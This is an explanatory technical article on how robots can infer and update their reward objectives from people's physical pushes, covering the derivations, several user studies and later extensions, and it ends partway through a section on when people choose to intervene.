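# Physical human corrections as evidence about a robot's objective

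## How a push becomes an estimate of the objective

Physical human-robot interaction is the part of robotics that deals with robots and people in direct contact, in factories, clinics and homes. Engineers have usually designed these robots to treat a person's push as a disturbance. The robot gives way so that nobody gets hurt, then carries on as before. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Rice University argued that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about what the robot should be doing. They used this idea to develop a method for a robot to revise its objective in the middle of a task. In this literature, a correction is a push, pull or twist by which a person means to change what the robot is doing.

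In their example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, next to the mug's owner. The arm holds the mug so high that it would break if it slipped. The owner pushes the arm down.

Under impedance control, the most common way of handling contact, the arm sinks under the hand and rises again when the hand lets go. Impedance control makes the arm behave like a damped spring around its planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the longer journal version of the work, write the torque that the motors apply as

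u_R = B(q̇_R − q̇) + K(q_R − q)

Here q stands for the arm's joint angles, q_R for the planned angles at that moment, and the dotted symbols for their rates of change. The stiffness K pulls the arm back harder the further it strays, and the damping B keeps it from oscillating. (The conference version prints the stiffness term with the opposite sign, which would drive the arm away from its plan.) A steady push therefore holds the arm off its planned path by roughly the push divided by the stiffness, and the arm returns to that path when the person lets go. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had already identified the weakness that the person can change the arm's actual path but not its planned one. The mug's owner has to keep pressing until the mug reaches the table.

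### The objective as a set of weights

The robot needs some record of why it chose its plan for a push to change that plan. A trajectory, written ξ, is the robot's whole path through time. A feature is a measurable aspect of the task, and its total along a trajectory is the feature count Φ(ξ). *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives typical definitions for an arm that carries a cup. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every time step. The laptop feature is zero while the cup is outside a set radius around the laptop, and grows as the cup moves further inside it.

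The reward weights θ are numbers, one per feature, that set how much each feature matters. A trajectory's reward, θ·Φ(ξ), is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by its weight. For example, a negative weight on height favours low paths.

Ordinary planning finds the best trajectory for known weights. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the problem, and Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, define it as recovering an unknown reward function from an expert's demonstrations. In most such work, the expert shows the robot a complete path, and the robot does better on its next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues instead wanted the arm to learn from a push and lower the mug during the current trip.

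Their model gives the robot and the person one shared reward at each moment:

r = θ·φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²

The state x is the arm's position and velocity, φ holds the feature values at that moment, and u_R and u_H are the torques from the robot and the person. The last term penalizes the person's effort, weighted by a positive constant λ, so the best outcome is for the robot to do the task properly without help. The designer supplies the list of features in advance. The person knows θ and the robot does not.

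To learn about θ from a push, the robot also needs a model of how people push. The method assumes a noisily rational person, who chooses better options with exponentially higher probability but does not always choose the best one:

P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) ∝ exp Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ)

Q is the total reward that follows if the arm receives this combined torque now and acts optimally afterwards, as though it knew θ. If one push is worth one more unit of reward than another, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) multiplies the reward by a factor β. The person pushes at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect rationality as β grows. The 2017 model has no such factor, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1.

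The older view of pushes as disturbances fits the same framework. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot treats a push as a random disturbance when it assumes that every push is equally likely. If it assumes this for every value of θ, Bayes' rule leaves its beliefs about θ unchanged. An engineer who uses impedance control alone has in effect assumed that pushes carry no information about the task.

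### Why the robot cannot solve the problem exactly

The robot's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts over time without seeing everything that determines its reward. The robot can measure its arm's position and velocity, but it cannot observe the objective's weights, and pushes are its only evidence about them.

An exact solution would specify the best action for every combination of arm state and belief, where a belief is a probability distribution over all possible weights. It would account for what the robot might learn later, so the robot might accept a small loss now by dipping the mug early to see whether the owner objects. It would also anticipate future pushes, because a push moves the arm and requires effort from the person as well as revealing something about θ.

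Solving the POMDP exactly takes far too much computation to do while someone is holding the arm. The physical state of a seven-joint arm already has fourteen numbers, the objective's weights add more, and the response must be ready within milliseconds or seconds. Losey and colleagues cite POMDP solvers that could not find an exact answer within one second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. Bajcsy and colleagues never meant to run such a solver. They use the POMDP to define the right response to a push, then reach a usable response through a series of simplifications, each of which loses something.

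### From the exact problem to a usable one

Losey and colleagues assume that the robot will know θ exactly at the next time step. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced this shortcut, called QMDP. It separates choosing an action under the current belief from updating that belief when a push arrives. Sutton and Barto note in their lecture slides *Partial Observability* that a method that assumes all uncertainty will disappear in one step cannot choose actions in order to gain information. The arm will therefore never dip the mug just to learn about θ. It also plans without expecting anyone to push it. Losey and colleagues consider the latter an advantage, because a robot should not rely on people to move it into place.

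Next, the robot stops tracking a distribution over the weights and keeps only a point estimate, θ̂. This is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable set of weights given the prior and the corrections so far. The robot no longer tracks how sure it is, which matters later for the question of when a robot should defer to a person.

Even with one set of weights, working out the best action for every state the arm might reach takes too long. The robot therefore plans one whole trajectory, ξ_R, which maximizes θ̂·Φ(ξ), and tracks it with the impedance controller. Trajectory optimizers search locally, so they can miss a better path that is very different from the current one. Another limitation, which Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge, is that preferences about the timing of a motion would need a different treatment.

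After each correction, the robot replans from the original start of the task, although replanning from the arm's present position would be quicker. If every new plan passed through that position, the spring would never stretch and the person would feel no resistance. Without that resistance, the person could not tell by touch where the robot planned to go or whether it needed another push.

The noisily rational model raises the same computational difficulty, since evaluating Q for each candidate θ means solving a planning problem each time. Here too the authors move from single actions to whole paths. They read the force as a rough indication of an intended trajectory, the path that the person would have liked, and construct it by bending the robot's own plan:

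ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

U_H contains the person's current torque and zeros at every other time. The constant μ sets how far a given push bends the path, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. If A were the identity matrix, only the waypoint under the person's hand would move, leaving a spike in the path. The chosen A ties each waypoint to its neighbours. For example, if three waypoints can move between fixed ends and A penalizes changes in velocity, a push that shifts the middle one by two centimetres shifts the other two by one centimetre each. The conference version uses a norm based on acceleration and the journal version uses one based on velocity, so the same push implies somewhat different paths in the two.

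Losey and O'Malley, who devised the deformation, used the bent path as the new plan for a short stretch, after which the arm returned to its original route. The robot learned nothing about the objective. Bajcsy and colleagues instead use the bent path as evidence about the objective and then plan a new path. In their example, a robot is heading past two obstacles when a person pushes it away from the nearer one. The robot raises its estimate of the weight on distance from obstacles, and its new plan keeps it farther from both.

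The observation model now concerns trajectories:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The robot uses the size of the bend as a proxy for the person's effort, which is probably the boldest of the simplifications. The person applied a force at one instant, and everything else in ξ_H comes from the designer's choice of μ and A. An owner who wants the mug lower for the next ten centimetres may push exactly like one who wants it lower all the way, and the robot will attribute the same intended trajectory to both.

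The method also assumes that the bent path is better than the plan. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, says that this assumption is still common in work on corrections, and that such work makes little use of when a person steps in. In the 2017 method, a time step without a push gives ξ_H = ξ_R and changes nothing, so the robot never treats a person's inaction as a sign of approval.

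### Deriving the update

If the corrections are independent given θ, the MAP estimate is the θ that maximizes the sum of ln P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) over all corrections so far, plus the log prior. This maximization is hard because the normalizer Z(θ) is the integral of the exponential above over every trajectory the person could have wanted.

Hoegerman and Losey give a small example that shows why Z cannot be left out. A robot must decide whether a person wants a cup horizontal or vertical, and the person shows it a perfectly horizontal cup. Under their reward formula, that demonstration scores −5 if the person wants horizontal and about −1.6 if the person wants vertical, so the raw scores wrongly favour vertical. But −5 is the best score any angle can reach under the horizontal objective, while the best under the vertical objective is 0. The demonstration therefore matches the best possible score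 for horizontal but falls about 1.6 short of the best for vertical, and the robot correctly infers that the person wants the cup horizontal.

Bajcsy and colleagues approximate Z by Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a second-order expansion around one point, so that the integral becomes a Gaussian with a known value. They expand around the robot's current plan and obtain

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − θ·Φ(ξ_R) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

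The reward of the current plan is now the baseline. A complete expansion would have two more factors, one for the slope of the exponent at the chosen point and one for the width of the Gaussian. Levine and Koltun, who expand around the expert's demonstrated path, keep both. Dropping the slope factor amounts to assuming that the current plan is the best path. It is the best path under θ̂, because the robot used θ̂ to choose it, but generally not under the other values of θ that the inference must compare with θ̂. Dropping the width factor ignores how the peak becomes sharper or flatter as θ changes.

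Where the effort penalty dominates the curvature, the logarithm of the missing slope factor grows with the square of the weights, so including the factor would limit them. Without it, the log-likelihood is linear in θ and increases without bound in the direction of the correction, so only the prior keeps the weights finite.

Hoegerman and Losey proved that replacing the normalizer Z with the best attainable reward becomes accurate as the person approaches perfect rationality. Their approximation finds the best trajectory separately for each θ, whereas the 2017 rule uses a single plan for every θ, which gives a one-line formula but is somewhat less accurate. For noisier people, they found that averaging over sampled trajectories did better. In simulations of three tasks with 100 simulated people each, the most accurate estimates came from a sampling method whose acceptance rule cancels Z.

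The rest is short. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the initial weights θ̂⁰ with variance α. The effort terms do not contain θ and drop out, which leaves the robot to maximize

Σ θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α

Setting the gradient to zero gives θ̂⁰ plus α times the sum of all the feature differences so far. Written one correction at a time, this is

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Each correction updates all the weights at once, raising a feature's weight if the intended trajectory has more of that feature than the plan and lowering it if it has less. The constant α, which is the variance of the prior, acts as the learning rate, so a designer who trusts the initial weights and chooses a small α gets a robot that learns slowly. A given feature difference moves the weights as far on the hundredth correction as on the first.

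Two earlier methods had arrived at nearly the same rule. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) learns costs under which the best plan imitates an expert's behaviour. The online form of this method, without its loss function, matches the update if ξ_H is treated as a new demonstration. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) presents the second method, coactive learning, with search engines and film recommendations in mind. The user returns a slightly improved result, not necessarily the best one, and the system adds the difference in features to its weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that if each improvement closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the best result, the average shortfall over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. That guarantee is encouraging for robots, but it depends on real improvements,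 and here the robot constructs the "improved" trajectory itself.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) derives the coactive rule as a gradient step on a simple loss and confirms that the Bayesian derivation leads to a similar update. It also lists the 2017 method among those that do not model noisy feedback. This is a fair description of the final update, which does not separate what the person intended from accidental motion, although the derivation starts by assuming a noisily rational person.

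### A worked example

Suppose the objective has two features, height above the table and distance from the person, with both weights at zero and α = 1. A fixed weight on path length makes the robot move in a straight line at first, as in the simulations by Losey and colleagues. We assume that the paths compared below are equally long. The robot's planned path has feature counts (0.8, 0.5). The owner pushes the mug down and drags it slightly closer in the process. The bent path has counts (0.5, 0.4).

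The difference is (−0.3, −0.1). The old weights were zero, so the new weights are also (−0.3, −0.1). The table lists the reward of several paths under the new weights.

| Path | Height | Distance from person | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| Bent path | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.19 |
| As low as the bent path, at the original distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Slightly higher than the bent path, much closer | 0.55 | 0.2 | −0.185 |

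The robot has learned to keep the mug low, as the owner wished, but it has also accidentally learned to come closer to the owner. It now ranks the bent path higher than the path that is low and keeps its distance. Its top-ranked path gives up a little of the height correction to move much closer. If the owner didn't mean to change the distance, undoing the mistake takes another push, one that raises the distance count by 0.1 and leaves the height unchanged. Losey and colleagues also tested a rule that updates only one feature per correction, to limit such unintended learning.

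## Experiments with simulated and real users

Between 2017 and 2022, Bajcsy, Losey and their colleagues tested the method on simulated people and on 22 real ones. The simulations let them measure how much the approximations hurt performance, because a computer can compute the slower QMDP solution for comparison if the simulated world is small enough.

### The cost of the approximations

Losey and colleagues replaced the arm with a point that carries a cup of coffee across a plane. The point starts in a straight line, but the simulated person wants the cup nearer the table and guides the point back whenever it strays too far from the preferred path.

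The simulations compared impedance control, the online method and the QMDP. The QMDP robot kept a full belief, but only over two values of the table weight, 0 and 1, and it began with a probability of 0.1 on the correct value, 1. Regret measured how much less reward a path earned than the best path under the true weights. When the simulated person pushed as the noisily rational model predicts, normalized regret was 0.55 for the QMDP and 0.62 for the online method. The gap was also small when the person simply guided the point back to the preferred path, and impedance control did much worse than either.

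This result covers only the later steps of the derivation. Neither the QMDP robot nor the online method acts to gain information, so the simulation cannot show how much performance is lost by not doing so. The researchers also chose the learning rate α so that the online method's first estimate matched the QMDP's first belief. On a real arm there is no QMDP solution to match, so the designer has to set α some other way.

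In another simulation, the person wanted the robot to keep a cup away from a laptop. One robot only followed the path as bent by each push, while the other used the bent path to learn how much weight to give to keeping away from the laptop. After four corrections, the learning robot followed the preferred path unaided. The other robot needed more corrections because each push changed only part of its path.

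The journal paper contradicts itself about effort in this comparison. According to one sentence, the person expends more effort with learning, but according to the figure's caption and the conclusion of the same paragraph, the person expends less. Bajcsy's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), repeats the contradiction. The sentence reporting more effort is probably a mistake, since a person who makes fewer corrections will usually push less.

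Bending the planned trajectory is a stronger baseline than impedance control alone. Losey and O'Malley had already found that adding it to impedance control reduced people's effort and improved the arm's movement. Neither user study included it, so we cannot tell from them how much of the benefit to real people comes from learning an objective and how much would come from any robot that changes its plan after a push.

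### Learning against impedance control

For the first user study, Bajcsy and colleagues recruited ten people aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community. All had technical backgrounds, but none had previously used the robot, a seven-joint JACO2 arm made by Kinova. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup, but a fault in the arm's objective made it tilt the cup, carry it too high above the table, or pass it over a laptop.

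Every participant worked with both a learning robot and one that used impedance control alone, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants attempted each task twice with each robot, after a practice task in which the arm came too close to them. Before each task, the researchers showed them the robot's original path and a desired path, and asked them to get the robot to follow the desired path with as little physical intervention as possible.

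The researchers measured effort by adding up the size of the person's torques over the task, and they also recorded how long the person was in contact with the arm. Task cost was the difference between the executed path and the target path on the one feature that needed correcting. Learning improved all three measures:

- effort: F(1,116) = 86.29
- interaction time: F(1,116) = 75.52
- task cost: F(1,116) = 21.85

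An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the scatter within them, and all three here correspond to p < 0.0001. By the usual conversion, the choice of robot accounts for about 43 percent of the variation in effort, 39 percent in interaction time and 16 percent in task cost, after setting aside the effect of first or second attempt. The smaller figure for cost makes sense because a determined person can hold an impedance-controlled arm near the right path for the whole trip, in which case the robot's mistake shows up mainly as effort.

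These F values probably overstate the evidence. Ten people each made two attempts at each of three tasks with each of two robots, for a total of 120 attempts. Subtracting the four cell means (two robots by two attempt numbers) leaves 116, the error degrees of freedom the researchers report. This suggests that they treated each person's repeated attempts as independent observations, although they describe the analysis as repeated-measures. Someone who pushes hard tends to do so every time, so twelve attempts by one person carry less information than twelve attempts by twelve people.

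The survey does not have this problem. Each participant rated each robot once on a seven-point scale, and the error degrees of freedom are nine, which is correct for ten participants. In the table, higher scores are always better.

| What participants rated | Impedance | Learning | F(1,9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | 118.56 |
| Robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 | 85.25 |
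| Robot collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 | 55.86 |
| Response to corrections was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.06 |
| Response to corrections was unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.89 |

The gaps in the first three rows are so wide that the direction of the result is hard to doubt, even with ten people. But some of the gap in understanding comes from the study's design. One of the four statements behind that score was that the robot learned from the participant's corrections, which the impedance robot could not do.

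Learning did not make the robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode". This is probably because a slight change in a weight can cause a large change in the best path. For example, a route over the laptop may remain the best one through several small updates, until one more update makes a route around it better. The person then feels no change for a while, followed by a large one. An impedance-controlled arm makes the same error every time, so its behavior is easy to anticipate.

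Another limitation is that the researchers chose the objective and showed it to the participants, because they could not measure each person's own preferences. The study therefore tests whether people can push a robot toward a path they have just seen. It leaves out the harder part of the inference problem, which is whether the robot can discover a preference that the person has never put into words or is still working out while watching the arm move.

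The researchers also gave the robot an objective with only two features in each task, path length and the feature that needed correcting, and only the second feature's weight could change. A push in the laptop task could raise or lower the laptop feature's weight, but it could not teach the robot anything about the table or the cup's angle, so unintended learning of the kind in the mug example was impossible.

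### Unintended learning and the one-feature rule

People find it hard to change one aspect of a seven-joint arm's movement without changing others. A person who pushes a cup down will often tilt it too. Bajcsy and colleagues wrote in their plain-language account of the first study that learning methods must allow for how hard it is to physically teach a complex and possibly unfamiliar robot. They introduced the one-feature-at-a-time rule in 2018 to address this. The abstract, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), gives the same motivation, that real users do not provide ideal corrections.

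The rule assumes that at any one moment the person means to change a single feature, and the robot has to guess which. Write ΔΦ for the difference in feature counts between the bent path and the plan. If the person wanted to change only weight i, and pushed perfectly, the feature counts would shift in the direction

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_R)/∂θ̂_i

This is the change in the robot's best path, measured in features, when weight i changes slightly. Real pushes only roughly follow that direction, so Losey and colleagues model them as

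P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp |J_i · ΔΦ|

The absolute value is there because the person may want either more or less of a feature. The robot picks the feature with the highest likelihood.

Computing J_i would require replanning for slightly different weights while the person is still pushing. The researchers avoid this by assuming that a change in weight i mainly changes feature i. The likelihood is then highest for the feature whose count changed most, so the robot updates that feature's weight as before and leaves the others unchanged. This comparison makes sense only if all the features are on a common scale, so the researchers normalize them.

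In the mug example, the owner's push changed the feature counts by (−0.3, −0.1), where the −0.1 came from an accidental drag toward the owner. Height changed most, so the one-feature rule sets the weights to (−0.3, 0). The bent path and the equally low path that keeps its original distance both score −0.15. The path that comes much closer but is slightly higher scores −0.165. The robot has learned to carry the mug low, and moving closer to the owner does not improve a path's score.

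The one-feature rule can also update the wrong weight. Suppose the owner is clumsier and the same attempt to lower the mug changes the counts by (−0.2, −0.25). The rule sets the weights to (0, −0.25), so the robot learns from the accidental change and ignores the intended one. With the ordinary update, the robot would at least have learned that the mug should be lower. The one-feature rule also discards part of each correction when a person wants to change two things at once, though the robot can pick a different feature at the next time step while the push continues.

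Losey and colleagues first tried the one-weight rule in the simulated plane, with separate weights for height above the table and distance from the person. Only the table weight was wrong. When a simulated person corrected perfectly, this rule and the ordinary rule, which updates all the weights, performed identically. They then added random noise to the corrections, with a bias that tended to pull the cup toward the person's body. Over 100 simulations, the simulated person corrected the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps under the ordinary rule and 3.56 under the one-weight rule. Under the ordinary rule, the person spent much of the second half of the task undoing what the robot had learned by accident in the first half.

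The drop of about a third is a fair demonstration of the mechanism, but the researchers built the simulated person to make the kind of mistake that the rule repairs. A user study would have to measure how often real people's accidental changes are smaller than their intended ones.

### The rule with real people

The second user study had twelve participants aged 18 to 30, again from the Berkeley community, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup across a table, and its objective contained path length, height above the table and the cup's angle. In a two-by-two design, each participant worked with both update rules, once when only the height weight was wrong and once when the height and angle weights were both wrong. As in the first study, the researchers showed participants the desired path.

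The analysis was also more careful because it treated the participant as a random effect, which allows for people who are consistently better or worse at correcting the robot. The table gives the results for the one-feature rule relative to the rule that updates every weight.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of final weights with the true ones | No significant difference | Better |
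| Regret of the final learned path | No improvement | Lower |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Closer to target | Closer to target |
| Height on the final learned path | Further from target | Closer to target |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Interaction time and force | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The clearest result is that fewer updates moved a weight away from its true value, with F(1,81) = 44.91 for the angle and 22.02 for the height. This is direct evidence that real people's pushes cause unintended learning and that the rule reduces it. The agreement score in the first row is weaker evidence because Losey and colleagues define it as the dot product of the true and estimated weights, which can rise when the estimated weights get larger, even if their direction doesn't improve.

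When only the height weight was wrong, the one-feature rule protected the already correct angle weight but learned the height weight less accurately than the ordinary rule (p < 0.001). In simulation, the one-feature rule had shown a clear advantage in this situation. The clumsy push in the mug example offers a plausible explanation. Whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot would have discarded the information about height, which was the only thing the person was trying to teach.

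The researchers suggest that the rule is more useful when the teaching task is more complex, and they expect most real tasks to involve several wrong weights. But two tasks are weak evidence for a trend, and a robot does not know in advance how many of its weights are wrong.

The reduction in corrections seen in simulation did not appear with people either. Participants pushed for about as long and about as hard under both rules, and the regret of the path that the arm actually travelled did not differ significantly overall between the rules. Better final weights could still help the next time the robot carries a cup, but neither study had the robot reuse what it had learned on a new task. Bajcsy and colleagues had listed how and when to do that as an open question in 2017.

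Participants rated the one-feature robot as better at updating what they meant to change (p = 0.031) and as less likely to need a correction undone (p < 0.01). They did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it, or find its mistakes easier to undo. The researchers had told them which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so that they would not spend the task figuring it out. Some participants' ratings may therefore reflect the explanation as much as the robot's behavior, and some participants may have pushed more carefully along one feature at a time because they knew the robot would learn only one.

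## How people correct robots, and models revised to fit

In both user studies, participants corrected features that were already on the robot's list. But a designer cannot list everything people care about, and the 2017 update cannot detect when a push concerns something unlisted. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm nearer the table, so the robot infers that she wants it to stay low. Researchers call such a mismatch between the robot's model and the truth misspecification.

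### Pushes the robot cannot explain

Bobu and colleagues' remedy uses β, the factor for how rational the person appears to be, which the 2017 method in effect fixed at 1. They estimate it separately for each push. The robot bends its path as before and records the resulting feature counts. It then computes u_H*, the smallest push that would have produced the same counts, and compares the two:

β̂ = k / [2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u_H*‖²)]

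Here k is the number of components in the push. Suppose the robot models only height, and a push has one vertical and one horizontal component. If the person pushes 10 units down and 1 sideways, the smallest push that would lower the arm as far is 10 units straight down. The squared magnitudes of these two pushes differ by 1, so β̂ is 1. If the person pushes 2 units down and 10 sideways, the smallest equivalent push is 2 units straight down. The squared magnitudes differ by 100, so β̂ is 0.01. The second push is such an inefficient way to lower the arm that the person probably wanted something else. One weakness of the formula is that β̂ also depends on force. In this example, doubling a push divides β̂ by four, so a forceful person looks less rational than a gentle one who pushes in the same direction.

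To learn what values of β̂ to expect, the researchers had twelve people push a robot arm that did not learn from the pushes. Each person tried to change the arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The researchers then ran the inference with different feature lists, so that the robot could explain a given push with one list but not with another. Explained pushes had a significantly higher β̂ (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), but by the usual conversion from F, this difference accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation. Unexplained pushes clustered near zero, while explained ones ranged widely. A high β̂ is therefore good evidence that the robot's feature list includes the relevant feature, but a low one may just mean that the push was clumsy.

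The robot uses β̂ to decide how much to learn:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + αw(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The factor w is the robot's estimate of the probability that its known features explain the push. When w = 1, the update is the same as the 2017 rule, and when w = 0, the weights don't change.

Twelve people then tried both rules on an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The new rule led to lower regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), but the rules did not differ significantly when it had the feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning under the new rule, but they did not rate the robot as better at understanding them or at completing the task. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push it cannot interpret does less damage but still doesn't do what the person wanted.

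In their 2020 extension, Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to full demonstrations and found two ways it can fail. They asked twelve people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, and from one such path it inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Adding features makes this error more likely, because some combination of them is more likely to fit any one demonstration.

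The second failure occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. Because the table feature counts every time step, the ideal path drops straight down and then runs just above the surface. Most people lowered the arm gradually, so the robot had difficulty explaining a single demonstration even though it had the right feature. It identified the feature once it had all twelve demonstrations.

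### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when β̂ falls below a threshold. The person answers with feature traces, which are short movements of the robot's arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

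A small neural network learns the feature from these traces. Its training assumes that the feature's value falls along each trace, allowing for some error, and that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. Every pair of points on a trace supplies a comparison, so ten traces of 39 points each yield more than 7,400 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the push it could not explain to update the weight in the usual way.

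The researchers compared learning from feature traces with training a network to learn the whole reward from complete demonstrations. On three tasks with a real robot arm, feature traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more data points. A trace isolates one feature, while a demonstration combines all the features with the person's weighting of them. Traces also cover places that a good demonstration would avoid, such as the space directly above the laptop.

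Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out work with the real arm. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. However, the researchers had told participants which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot because its movement feels wrong may not know which feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature like comfort may be too abstract to demonstrate. A later version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also lets people teach each feature in advance and then demonstrate how to combine them.

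Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains a reward model from scratch, without a feature list. It assumes that the behavior a person shows is better than nearby alternatives. The model can represent preferences that no designer thought of, but it must learn both what matters and how much from the same few pushes. Bobu and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a single correction is very little data for learning both.

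### Keeping track of uncertainty

Even with a complete feature list, one push can fit several objectives. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, and so also away from a nearby table that the robot could cross. A robot that keeps only a point estimate of the objective will avoid both afterwards, although the person may be happy for it to cross the table.

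Their robot uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the set of reward weights, and each corrected path supplies a measurement of its feature counts. The update looks familiar:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The fixed learning rate α is replaced by a matrix K, which the robot recalculates after each correction from its current uncertainty. In the simplest case, there is one weight, the person's preference stays constant, and a change of one unit in the weight changes the feature count by one unit. K is then P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the robot's estimate and N is the variance of the noise in the corrections. If both start at 1, K shrinks from 1/2 for the first correction to 1/3 for the second and 1/101 for the hundredth.

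The robot can also act on its uncertainty. While a person is available to teach it, the robot can choose a starting position, or a layout in a virtual environment, where the next correction will reduce its uncertainty most. This restores some of the information-seeking that the QMDP shortcut removed. When no more corrections are coming, the robot can act cautiously and avoid the table. Losey and O'Malley found in simulations that robots learned faster when they tracked and used their uncertainty.

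In return, the filter needs a stronger assumption about people. It treats each correction as an attempt at the best possible path, missed through random error, whereas coactive learning requires only an improvement. Before a person makes a correction, the robot can also calculate how much that correction will reduce its uncertainty. This helps with planning, but it means that the robot's uncertainty can shrink even when successive corrections contradict each other. The filter also doesn't help with a missing feature, since its uncertainty covers only the weights of features on the list.

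### Corrections that belong together

The 2017 derivation multiplies the probabilities of separate corrections, which assumes that each one makes sense on its own. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) presents a task in which this assumption fails. Two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries toward the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push toward the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and a push on the other arm restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation will infer that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

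Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of n pushes instead:

D(θ) = Σ δⁿ⁻ⁱ θ·Φ(ξ_i) − γ Σ ‖u_i‖²

Here ξ_i is the path after the i-th push u_i, δ gives earlier paths less influence, and γ sets the penalty for effort. For each candidate θ, the robot compares this score with the best score any sequence of n pushes could achieve. Computing the best score is slow, so the researchers do it in advance. The comparison solves the problem with the bag. Even the best sequence has to deform the bag briefly, so a brief squeeze is weak evidence against an objective that rewards keeping its shape.

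Nine people each corrected the arms in five trials, and the robot had to pick the right objective from three candidates. It succeeded 82 percent of the time when it considered the sequence of pushes, 53 percent when it used only the final path, and 31 percent when it treated the pushes as independent. Guessing would succeed 33 percent of the time, so the independent model did no better than chance, though the researchers designed the task to make it fail. In an easier simulated task with a single robot, the final path alone worked about as well as the full sequence. The precomputed scores also depend on the robot's initial plan and a limited set of candidate weights, so the method is harder to use when the weights can take any value.

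### When people step in

All of these models interpret a push after it happens, but they explain little about why the person pushed at that moment or let other mistakes pass. Researchers often assume that people intervene when a robot is about to make a mistake, that they can tell when it is about to do so, and that they balance precision against physical effort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions with 60 people.

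Each participant supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place colored shapes in matching holes. The more competent robot was scripted to succeed on 75 percent of attempts, and the less competent one on 25 percent. The arm also moved in one of three ways: predictable motion took a short, direct route, legible motion exaggerated its direction to reveal the target early, and illegible motion headed for the wrong targets first. Ten people saw each of the six combinations. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a fixed script and everyone received the full payment.

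The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later than the less competent one. They reported that people corrected it earlier when the robots' motion was predictable or legible. With legible motion, for example, people stepped in with 16 percent of the competent robot's path remaining, compared with 4 percent of the less competent robot's. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The table gives the reported averages for people's decisions about whether to intervene.

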